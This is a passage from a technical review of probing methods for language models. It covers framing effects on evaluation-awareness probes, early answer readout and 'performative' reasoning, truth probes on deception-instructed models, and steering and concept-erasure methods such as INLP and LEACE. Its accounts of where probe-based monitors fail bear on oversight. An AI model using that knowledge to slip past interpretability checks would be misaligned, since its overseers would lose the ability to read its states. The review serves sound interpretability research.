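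*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that the wording of a prompt's framing affects a probe's direction even when the task text stays the same. Each direction is the average hidden state on prompts that announce an evaluation minus the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each framing and paired every version of one with every version of the other, which gives 36 directions per model. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Directions built with the same pair of framings from separate halves of the data had a similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, for directions built with different pairs. The directions have something in common, but they depend mostly on the experimenter's choice of words.

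The choice of which framings to contrast can reverse a finding. Two published studies disagreed about whether scores for evaluation awareness rise or fall with model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, Noël kept one evaluation framing fixed and changed only the framing it was contrasted with, and the correlation between score and size (on a log scale) went from +0.94 to −0.82. Of all 36 pairs of framings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for a given pair largely held up on separate halves of the test items, and both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. Adding framings makes comparisons between models more reliable, while adding test items hardly helps. Noël estimates that a fair comparison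 needs about nine framings, on the generous assumption that the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

The test set behind these scores was also flawed, because a classifier that only counted words separated its two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. The usual score takes the best layer and ignores the direction's sign, so even a meaningless direction scores above zero. Noël built meaningless directions from one study's released data by randomly flipping the sign of each contrasting pair. For four models, these directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. But in the other study, of 15 models, the correlation between score and model size fell only slightly, from 0.600 to 0.561, after the one correction that the released data allowed.

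For the planet question, a probe fitted on "I think the answer is C" should also be tested on "A reliable expert suggests the answer is C", and fitting it on many wordings from the start would be better. A probe that transfers to unfamiliar wordings, beats the text-only baselines and fails on random labels provides good support for premise 2.

### Reading the final answer early

Probes for the model's eventual answer have all these problems, and their results are also easy to misinterpret. Even if a probe can predict the answer long before the model gives it, the answer may not yet be settled.

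In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a probe to predict a model's final answer from its internal state just before it starts to reason. On three two-option tasks, about anachronisms, social norms and sports, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for all but one model-task pair. On logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88, so the probe does worse when the model still has to work out the answer. Adding the probe's direction to the states during the reasoning often flipped the answer, although they also added it at the tokens where the model writes the answer. They doubt that the direction represents a specific choice. It may represent a general concept, such as "implausible", from which the answer follows in context.

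In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answer letter of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at each point in their written reasoning. They used a probe, cut the reasoning short to force an immediate answer, and had a different model read the reasoning so far and identify which answer, if any, it had reached. On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the model reading the text became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern "performative" reasoning, in which the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

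The forced answers are the best evidence for this, because they show that the model can already produce the letter. The comparison with the text reader is weaker evidence. The text reader's instructions let it reply "N/A" when the reasoning did not yet point to an answer, so that it would not solve the question itself. It therefore reports what the model has disclosed so far, while the probe predicts the final answer. On an easy question, anyone who knows the right answer can predict what a good model will say before the model processes any tokens. We would therefore expect the probe to predict the answer early whether the model has already settled on it or would still change it if the reasoning went badly.

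Some uses of a probe require only that it predict the model's answer. For example, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. There is also some evidence that the probe's confidence tracks real uncertainty. The model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation about half as often in responses where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 times per step, against 0.045 in the rest). The successful probes used attention to combine the states of all the tokens so far, whereas linear probes on single tokens were close to chance.

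A probe can also identify its target indirectly. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used small symbolic worlds to look for traces of the path a model had not taken. One version of the experiment had a flaw: a probe that identified the chosen option could work out the unchosen one by elimination. A probe for "the option the model considered and rejected" would have the same flaw on the planet question if only B and C were serious candidates. In an earlier test, a baseline that used the text and the model's choice scored 0.195, and the probe scored 0.020.

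### The next option to be named

A model that weighs several options in writing has to name them, and just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain whatever it needs to write it. A probe that appears to detect the final answer could therefore be detecting the next few characters instead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) introduces a control for this called emission-controlled dual-target probing.

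Their main task, DecisionDepth, is a set of artificial puzzles with several candidate answers, built so that no surface feature identifies the right one. The model writes out its reasoning and then answers. Han and colleagues kept the runs with correct answers and found the first place where the model names a wrong candidate before it has named the right one. They took the model's state at the token just before that candidate's name and fitted the same kind of small probe to it twice, once to predict the candidate about to appear and once to predict the final answer. The two targets always differ at this position, so a probe can't score well on one by reading the other.

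The two targets also have different chance levels. With five candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right one time in five. But the next candidate to be named is always a wrong one here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would be correct one time in four. Han and colleagues hold the next mention to that stricter standard. Their emission gap is the difference between the two scores after subtracting chance from each:

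emission gap = (accuracy on next mention − its chance level) − (accuracy on final answer − its chance level)

For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe predicted the next mention with .966 accuracy (chance .234) and the final answer with .221 accuracy (chance .186). Measured above chance, these are .732 and .035, a gap of about .70. The gap for Llama 3.1 8B was .575. In Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it in its conclusion. Accuracy was .182 sixteen tokens before the name, .393 four tokens before and .857 one token before, then fell to .389 two tokens after. Someone who tested an answer probe only at the last token before the name would get a high score and could easily mistake it for evidence of a decision.

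A score of .221 might only mean that the probe is insensitive. To check, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the right candidate's own vector to each state, then refitted the probe. Accuracy on the final answer rose to .975 with the signal at full strength, .317 at a tenth of that strength, and .249 at a thirtieth, still above the .221 without a planted signal. So the probe would have detected even a faint signal of this kind. But the test does not rule out that the model encodes its answer in some other form.

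### A setting where the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues then found the opposite pattern. They gave Qwen3-8B questions from MMLU, let it think at length before answering, and used a probe that combines all the tokens so far, like Boppana and colleagues' probe. They tested it wherever the next answer letter the model mentioned differed from its final answer. Over 467 questions, the probe beat its baseline by .628 when predicting the final answer and by only .230 when predicting the next letter mentioned.

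There is good evidence that the probe reads the model's final answer from its states. The probe beat the baseline by .402 even before the model had mentioned any option letter, so it was not copying from the text. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was not just solving the question. The size of the difference between the results for the two targets is harder to interpret, because the next mention keeps changing during a run while the final answer stays the same. This makes the next mention harder to predict regardless of what the states contain.

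The reason for the reversal is unclear because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed at once. One possibility is that DecisionDepth puzzles take several steps, so the model hasn't solved them when it names its first wrong candidate, whereas it can recall many MMLU answers immediately. A follow-up on MMLU fits this explanation. It tested Qwen3.5-4B, which had the large emission gap on DecisionDepth, and found that the final answer was more readable than the next mention. But Han and colleagues set the rules for that run after some of its probes had failed their checks, and they treat it as exploratory.

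Han and colleagues had planned to separate the factors by running both models on both tasks with the same kind of probe. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next mention did not train reliably. In the Qwen3-8B run, some finished with a higher error on their training data than they started with. Han and colleagues published no accuracies for these runs and warn that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is missing from the states. A simpler probe had read the next mention with .966 accuracy on the same task in Qwen3.5-4B. They do not dispute the measurements of Boppana and colleagues, only the inference from a readable answer to a settled decision. Anyone making that inference should at least report how well the same probe reads the next mention at the same positions.

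### When a probe does better than the model's answer

A probe sometimes gives the right answer when the model gives the wrong one, and researchers often describe this as knowledge that the model has but doesn't express. In an extreme case, Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained a single change that made it invalid. The model answered YES every time. A linear probe on the model's hidden states, tested on forms of argument that were not in the probe's training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

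Before looking for hidden knowledge, one can check the answer score, here the score for YES minus the score for NO. This requires no probe or training. Its AUROC was 0.887, so the model scored valid conclusions higher than invalid ones most of the time. But all the scores were positive. If valid conclusions score around +5 and invalid ones around +3, the model says YES to both, even though the scores separate them perfectly. Requiring a score of about 2.9 for a YES, instead of 0, raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on unseen forms of argument. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mostly because it lowered the scores until they were centred on zero.

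| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of the model's choice | AUROC of the answer score | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | .500 | .887 | .964 |
| 4B | .923 | .979 | .989 |
| 8B | .943 | .980 | .989 |

The model computes its answer score from the final hidden state, and its choice from the answer score. Each step can lose information but can't add any, so a good probe should do at least as well as the answer score, and the answer score at least as well as the choice. In the 0.6B model, most of the loss occurs in the last step, from answer score to choice, where anyone with access to the output probabilities can recover it. The probe's remaining advantage over the answer score is 0.076, and it shrinks to about 0.01 in the larger models. The probe should have some advantage anyway, because it was trained on labelled examples of this exact task and the answer score was not fitted to them.

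The probe also relies partly on cues other than logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, leaving nothing for a conclusion to follow from, a probe still scored 0.817, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sound odd. When the alteration only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. On these items, the probe must be detecting something the model worked out from the premises.

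Comparing the probe with the answer score helps tell failures apart. If the answer score ranks the cases well but the answers are bad, the threshold is wrong. If the probe does well and the answer score is at chance, the model has computed something that its output doesn't reflect. If both are near chance, this kind of probe has nothing to recover. Villuri and colleagues tried this comparison on a task about following directions on a grid, where the wrong answers gave no clue by themselves. With long routes, the answer score reached only 0.538 and the probe 0.581. With short routes, the answer score reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a wider gap than in any of the logic experiments. The answer score therefore does not always recover most of what a probe can find.

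The gap does not close completely in better models either. The 4B model got 82 of the 1,200 logic questions wrong, and on those questions a probe fitted to other forms of argument gave the correct verdict 63.4% of the time. So in many of these runs, the correct verdict could be read from the hidden state even though the model gave the other answer.

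## Information that can be read but is not used

Premise 3 of the argument from a readout to a cause is that later layers read the same part of the state that the probe reads. A probe can pass every control for premise 2 even when premise 3 is false, as the probe on unit c did in the toy network.

### Why a probe can point the wrong way

Suppose a hidden state has two units, and both go up by 1 when the prompt contains a hint. The noise from prompt to prompt has a variance of 1 in the first unit and 0.01 in the second. The answer score equals the value of the first unit, and the rest of the model does not use the second.

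If the noise in the two units is independent and normally distributed, the best linear probe weights each unit by its shift divided by its variance. These weights are proportional to (1, 100), so the probe relies almost entirely on the second unit, where hinted and plain prompts overlap least. The gradient describes the model's own dependence on the units by listing the rate at which the answer score changes with each one. Here it is (1, 0), which is about 89 degrees from the probe's direction.

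Removing the component along (1, 100) from each state reduces the hint's effect on the answer score only from 1 to about 0.99. Steering works no better, because raising the score by 1 along the probe direction would require adding (1, 100) to the state, which would move the second unit by 1,000 standard deviations.

| Direction | AUROC for the hint | Angle from the gradient | Hint's effect on the score after removal |
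|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0° | 0 |
| Difference between the class averages, (1, 1) | 0.92 | 45° | 0 |
| Best probe, (1, 100) | almost 1 | 89° | 0.99 |

The most accurate direction in the table is the worst one to intervene on. Removing the probe direction changes nothing, even though this model uses the hint through the first unit. A failed intervention therefore doesn't show that the hint is irrelevant.

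In real networks, the gradient changes from one state to the next because the later layers are not linear. Thousands of units also carry overlapping information, so very different directions may separate the labels almost equally well.

### A truth probe split into sparse features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe reads with what affects the answer in Gemma-2-9B. They showed the model factual statements and instructed it to respond deceptively with "True" or "False". A probe from earlier work separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

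To compare the two, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

state ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the amount of that feature in the current state. Training keeps most of these amounts at zero for any one state, and people can often recognise what the remaining features respond to. The rebuilt states only approximate the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 in this case.

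Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe's weights. The gradient ranking measures how much a slight change in the amount of a feature changes the score for "True" minus the score for "False". The top 100 features on the two lists had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority.

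They then subtracted groups of features from the state and let the run continue. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% of answers (with 16 features) and 27% (with 54). Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random ones 1%. The model gave a valid "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of a broken model. In a further comparison, every group had 16 features:

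| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributors to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The gradient ranking did surprisingly badly. It measures how sensitive the score is to changes in a feature, but removing a feature that is hardly ever active has little effect, even if the score is very sensitive to it. To a first approximation, the effect of removing a feature is its activation multiplied by its gradient. The probe ranking also ignores activation. The features in the first row come from a method that accounts for it.

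Despite the paper's title, premise 3 holds for this probe. Removing its whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, and removing just the 16 features that contributed most to its output had nearly the same effect. The experiment undermines the shortcut of listing the features that best match a probe's weights and assuming that the model uses them.

In one run of 800 statements, the flips lowered the share of correct answers from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 flips replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Of the 90 flips, 86 went from "True" to "False", partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times. The features supported the answer "True", and removing them made "False" more likely whether or not it was right, so the flips did not make the model more honest.

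Tiwari and colleagues also tried a logistic regression probe, the standard kind, but left it out of the main analysis because its most heavily weighted features depended on how strongly they penalised large weights. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty strength they tried, but the lists of its top 30 features at the weakest and strongest penalties had only 7% of their combined entries in common. Probes with similar training accuracy could therefore rely on largely different features.

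Sparse features don't always isolate the information a network uses. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku by repeatedly revising its hidden states. Linear probes recovered the puzzle constraints with about 90% accuracy, but removing the probe directions did no more damage than removing random ones. Removing sparse features did more damage, but removing the top-ranked features was not consistently more damaging than removing random sets of the same size.

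### Textbook algorithms that were not in use

Probe results are especially persuasive when the decoded quantities are the steps of a known method. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to report one digit of a number written in another base. The digit at position D (counted from zero on the right) of a number N in base B is the remainder when N / Bᴰ, rounded down, is divided by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, 255 / 16 is about 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15. Three such networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in the training data.

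At the token that specifies D, linear probes recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 1.00, and the quotient N / Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. A linear formula using only the three inputs reached 0.25 and 0.50 respectively, so both quantities were much easier to read from the network's states than from the prompt. The network seemed to work through the formula at that token and pass the result on.

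Darade and Thorat tested this by patching what the answer positions receive from that token, using values from a second prompt. When the second prompt had a different number or a different base, the model kept its original answer every time. When it had a different D, the model gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. This route therefore carried only information about which digit to return. If it had carried the quotient, changing the number or the base would also have changed the answer.

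The probes had also recovered many of these quantities from untrained networks with random weights, so decoding them from a trained network did not show that it had learned to compute them. Darade and Thorat don't claim that the textbook method is absent. They did not analyse the answer positions in detail, and the networks could still carry out the method there.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested models on strings such as ([{}]), in which every bracket has to close in the right order. Predicting a closing bracket requires identifying the most recently opened bracket that is still open. A model could also track how many brackets are open, known as the depth. In four of their two-layer models, linear probes explained between 71% and 89% of the variance in depth, but removing the probe's direction did not lower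 accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing position to the correct opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4.

The attention result is convincing, but the evidence that the models ignore depth is weaker. Sharma and colleagues probed states from the final block, where removing information comes too late to affect the attention step that finds the opening bracket. A probe on these states also identified the most recent open bracket with perfect accuracy, and removing that direction did far less damage than blocking attention, even though the models certainly need this information. When they removed probe directions from the vectors that determine the attention weights, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 or more, from nearly 1. This test had no random-direction control,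 and the models are so small that removing eight random directions from the residual stream lowers accuracy by 48.5 points. Still, evidence that the models don't use depth in the final block doesn't show that they never use it.

### States that matter but are hard to read

A low probe score can also mislead. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. The model has one hidden state for each image patch and one for the CLS token, which it uses to produce its answer.

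Huang and Chang paired an image of two shapes with a copy missing one of them. They copied the model's state at the remaining shape's patch from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. That patch looks the same in both images, yet copying its state in the middle layers changed the model's count from 1 to 2. Probes on such patches recovered the count poorly in those layers but with over 90% accuracy in the final layers, where copying the state had no effect.

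| State | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch containing a shape | hard to read, changes the count | easy to read, no effect |
| CLS token | easy to read, no effect | easy to read, changes the count |

The model's architecture explains much of the right-hand column. The answer comes from the CLS token, so information in the patches after the last attention step cannot affect it. In the middle layers, the CLS token already contains a readable count, but the model probably keeps adding information from the patches, which would override anything the experimenters copied into the token.

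The probe had a harder task than the copied state, which makes the top-left cell less paradoxical. The probe had to identify the exact count from a single patch, whereas the copied state only had to shift the model's answer from one count to the next. With three shapes, copying one state raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3. A middle-layer patch seems to hold a partial signal that the model combines with others, which a probe on one patch can't do. A probe on one token position could likewise miss a hint whose effect is spread over several.

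### Comparing probes across models

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, asked whether language models do better on grammar tests when probes can read sentence structure from them more accurately. They fitted three kinds of probe to 32 models to recover which words in a sentence depend on which. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

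None of the three probe scores predicted the overall test score, and the best explained about 5% of the variation between models. Among 13 types of grammatical rule, only agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and its antecedent showed a significant correlation. This correlation may be a fluke, since a control probe for word meaning predicted performance on irregular word forms, where it should have been irrelevant. The probe was also a poor guide to results on individual sentences. On three of the four hardest sets of sentence pairs examined, whether the probe found the crucial link between two words matched whether the model passed in only about 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

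This is a good reason not to rank models by their probe scores, but it is only indirect evidence about premise 3. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on any states, so all 32 models might rely on the structure the probes recover and still differ on the test for other reasons.

### Steering along a probe direction

Steering tests a probe direction more directly. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tried it on six Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, using eight publicly released training checkpoints of each. At every checkpoint, Xun fitted probes on four types of task, added a vector of length 1 along each probe's direction at one layer, and compared the effect with that of vectors of the same length in random directions.

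The probes had an AUROC of at least .990 from step 1,000 onwards, but in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect of steering was indistinguishable from that of steering in a random direction. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering made the correct answer less likely, and in the fifth it made the correct answer more likely. Chance alone would produce about two such exceptions. No model showed a significant effect at its last checkpoint, so the data don't show when, or whether, the representations become causal. They support Xun's conclusion that representations become readable, but not that they become causal later.

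At step 1,000, a probe could read the property almost perfectly from the 12B model, but the model's own answer score was barely better than chance at the task, with an AUROC of 0.524. The model had had so little training that the probe may have been picking up something already visible in the wording of the prompt.

Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, in reply to the objection that a small push in one direction at one layer is too weak to show that the model doesn't use something. The push was also large early in training: at step 1,000, the 12B model's states had a typical component of 0.038 along the probe direction, so adding 1 was a change about 26 times that size. By the end of training, the typical component had grown to 2.16, and the same push was well within the ordinary range.

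But the measurements were too noisy to rule out small effects. The largest effect at length 1 in the study was 0.016 on the answer score, while a typical random direction moved the score by 0.029 in the 6.9B model and 0.033 in the 12B model. In the two-unit example, even a longer push along the probe direction would not reveal that the model uses the property, because the model uses it through a different direction. Xun accepts this limit and presents the result as a test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for writing. A push of the same length along the gradient would be a useful comparison. If it moved the score and the probe direction didn't, the cause would be the probe's direction rather than the size of the push.

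Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a case where steering alone would have been misleading. They asked eight models yes-or-no questions with prompts that contradict common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Linear probes recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, but the models gave that answer only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

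One study of Qwen2.5-7B derived a direction from the differences between paired prompts, in which the second prompt swaps the cause and the effect. Removing this direction reduced the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two prompts in a pair by 96%, while removing a random direction barely changed it. Moving the model's state a long way along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, so that test alone would have suggested that the direction is unused.

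The two results are compatible because accuracy changes only when an answer flips, whereas the second test detects any shift in the probabilities, just as a hint can raise the score for C without changing the letter chosen. The tests also used different questions, and the second involved only 30 pairs. Still, they show that counting flips can miss a real influence, so steering experiments should report the answer score.

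Ding and Zhang also tried a much stronger intervention. For 42 questions that the model had got wrong, they replaced the entire state at the last token with one from a similar question that agreed with common sense, and 57% of the answers became correct. This result supports the objection less than it seems to, because they made the replacement at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the state nearly determines the output. If the replacement only carried over the other question's "yes" or "no", it would still correct about half of the wrong answers.

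### When reading and use coincide

Some directions work well both for reading information and for changing the model's answer. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied facts such as Paris being part of France. They derived a direction for each parent concept, then subtracted "part of France" from the model's state for "Paris" and added "part of Germany". An edit succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent 75% of the time and the edits succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for edits using random directions of the same length. This test of success is fairly lenient, and the new parent became the model's top choice among all the options in only 31% of cases.

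The edits sometimes changed the model's output about related facts to match. After Sakata and colleagues edited the model to place Tiberias in Morocco instead of Israel, it also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia as the city's region, and Africa over Asia as its continent. A direction that only made the word "Morocco" more likely would not obviously do this.

Sakata and colleagues probably succeeded partly because of how they built their directions. Their method starts from the derivative of a later hidden state with respect to an earlier one, so it uses the model's own sensitivity, as the gradient does. Directions from an ordinary linear classifier succeeded 35% of the time, and directions from simple averages of the states 16%. The truth direction that Tiwari and colleagues removed didn't come from an ordinary classifier either. They estimated how the average state changes with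 a statement's truth, like the (1, 1) row in the two-unit example. Sakata and colleagues' results show that directions based on averages can do poorly and that classifier directions sometimes work. But there is least reason to expect a direction to match what the model reads if it was chosen only because it separates the labels.

The strength of the edits may also explain some of the difference between Sakata and colleagues' results and Xun's. Sakata and colleagues edited the state at every layer and scaled each edit to the length of the state, whereas Xun added a vector of fixed length at one layer. An edit is also more likely to change the answer if the property is close to the answer. Tiwari and colleagues intervened on truth at the last token before the model said "True" or "False", and Cox and colleagues flipped answers by adding the direction of a probe that predicted the answer itself.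 A hint is further from the answer, because the model has to carry it from the user's sentence to the position where it picks a letter.

A method that works well in one setting may fail in another. In Qwen3 14B, the directions that Sakata and colleagues found for animals and plants identified the correct parent 80% of the time, but steering with them succeeded only 12% of the time. When they fitted directions on one subject area and applied them to another in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy often held up while steering success dropped sharply, in some cases to almost zero. A hint probe could likewise stay accurate on unfamiliar wordings while the intervention fails, so the intervention has to be repeated on those wordings.

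## Removing the information a probe has found

If a property is necessary for a model's answer, removing it from the hidden state should change the answer. Erasure tests this necessity, and it addresses premise 3, that later layers read what the probe reads. But removing one direction may not remove all of the information. In the two-unit example, removing the best probe's direction left 99% of the hint's effect on the score, because the first unit still carried the hint.

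### Projecting out one probe after another

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with this by repetition:

1. Fit a linear probe with weights w to the saved states.
2. Subtract from every state its component along w, so that h becomes h − ((w·h)/(w·w))w. The probe now gives the same output for every state.
3. Fit a new probe to the altered states and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the commonest label.

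For a property with many possible values, each round removes about one direction per value. In the two-unit example, the first round removes the direction (1, 100). A second probe still detects the hint in the one direction that remains, with an AUROC of about 0.76. Removing that direction too erases the hint, along with everything else the two units held.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT, an early language model, needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from its final hidden states and counted how often it still predicted the right word. Without erasure, BERT was right 94% of the time, because in this version of the task the word was visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

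| Property erased | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
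| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing grammatical relations removed nearly all of the 768 dimensions of a state in this model, and the random control did almost as much damage. The result for coarse parts of speech is more convincing. The kind of error also supports it. When Elazar and colleagues repeated that erasure with the words hidden from the model, its predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

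The probes detected phrase boundaries well, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance (about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). The phrase-boundary result is better evidence than this correlation, because six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship and the number of directions removed varied greatly between them. However, Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may have used the boundaries in an earlier layer.

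In a second control, the researchers gave the erased label back to the model as an extra input and retrained its output step. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had evidently removed a good deal of other information along with the grammatical relations.

### The smallest edit that defeats every linear probe

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) found a way to avoid the repetition. They proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every value of the property. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear probe's average output over the states that share a value equals its output for the average of those states. With a convex loss, the usual kind for fitting probes, spreading the outputs around that average can't lower the loss. So if every value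 has the same average state, no linear probe can do better than one fixed output.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal with the smallest possible linear edit, measured by the mean squared change to the states. For a yes-or-no property, its formula comes down to

h′ = h − ((w·(h − m))/(w·d))d

where m is the average of all states, d is the difference between the two groups' averages, and w is the direction of the best least-squares probe. The probe direction measures how much of the property a state contains, and d determines what to subtract. A simpler method, mean projection, uses d for both jobs.

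In the two-unit example, the first unit also varies from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to the hint. An ideal erasure would leave that variation unchanged.

| Erasure | Hint's effect on the score afterwards | Unrelated variation left in the first unit |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe's direction only | 0.99 | almost 100% |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 0% |
| Mean projection | 0 | 50% |
| LEACE | 0 | 99% |

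The difference is just as large in BERT. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three erasures from the original experiment. With INLP, random removal did more damage than the real erasure for both grammatical relations and fine parts of speech, so neither result passed its control. LEACE removed 41 directions for grammatical relations, where INLP had removed 779. Word accuracy fell to 86.8% when LEACE erased grammatical relations, against 93.7% for random removal. It fell to 71.0% when LEACE erased fine parts of speech, against 94.0%. BERT does seem to use both properties, but the loss from erasing grammatical relations is about 7 points, not the 87 the original experiment suggested.

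LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, and only on the data used to fit the eraser. Suppose a unit is 0 on plain prompts and either +1 or −1, equally often, on hinted ones. Its average is 0 on both kinds of prompt, so LEACE changes nothing. But the unit's absolute value still separates hinted prompts from plain ones perfectly, and transformer layers can compute it because they are nonlinear.

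Later layers can also rebuild the property from other token positions. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erased parts of speech at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to the states that the earlier erasures had altered. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, so using it alone would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

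### Completeness and selectivity

A valid erasure has to be complete, removing the property in every form the model could use, and selective, removing nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both in BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The verb has to agree with "boy", so they intervened on that noun's number (singular or plural) and checked whether the number of "keys" stayed readable.

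They checked this with validation probes fitted on separate data in which the two numbers were independent. After a complete removal, the validation probe for the subject should give singular and plural 50% each. If it still gives plural 90%, it is 0.4 away from that target out of a possible 0.5, and completeness is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. Selectivity measures how little the other validation probe's output changes. If that output goes from 90% to 70%, it has moved 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, and selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

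Past a certain point, strengthening any of the tested methods made it more complete but less selective. At its best setting in the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same probes but pushes the state to the opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Three nonlinear methods that also set the opposite value were fairly complete (0.73 to 0.89) but not selective (0.37 to 0.40), although they did better than AlterRep in the earlier layers.

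I would be wrong to read INLP's 0.33 as the share of information removed.

The completeness score depends on how confident the validation probe is. A probe that assigned 90% probability to "plural" for every erased state would give a completeness of 0.2, even though its output no longer carried any information. Canby and colleagues suggest that the scores are also low because the validation probes were never trained on states like those that removal produces, since no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Their selectivity scores cover only one other property, and an erasure could leave that property intact while damaging many others.

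### When the probe picks up something else

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can give weight to unrelated features even when the property's own features separate the labels perfectly. Their proof applies to probes trained to maximize the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If an unrelated feature helps separate those examples, giving it some weight widens the margin.

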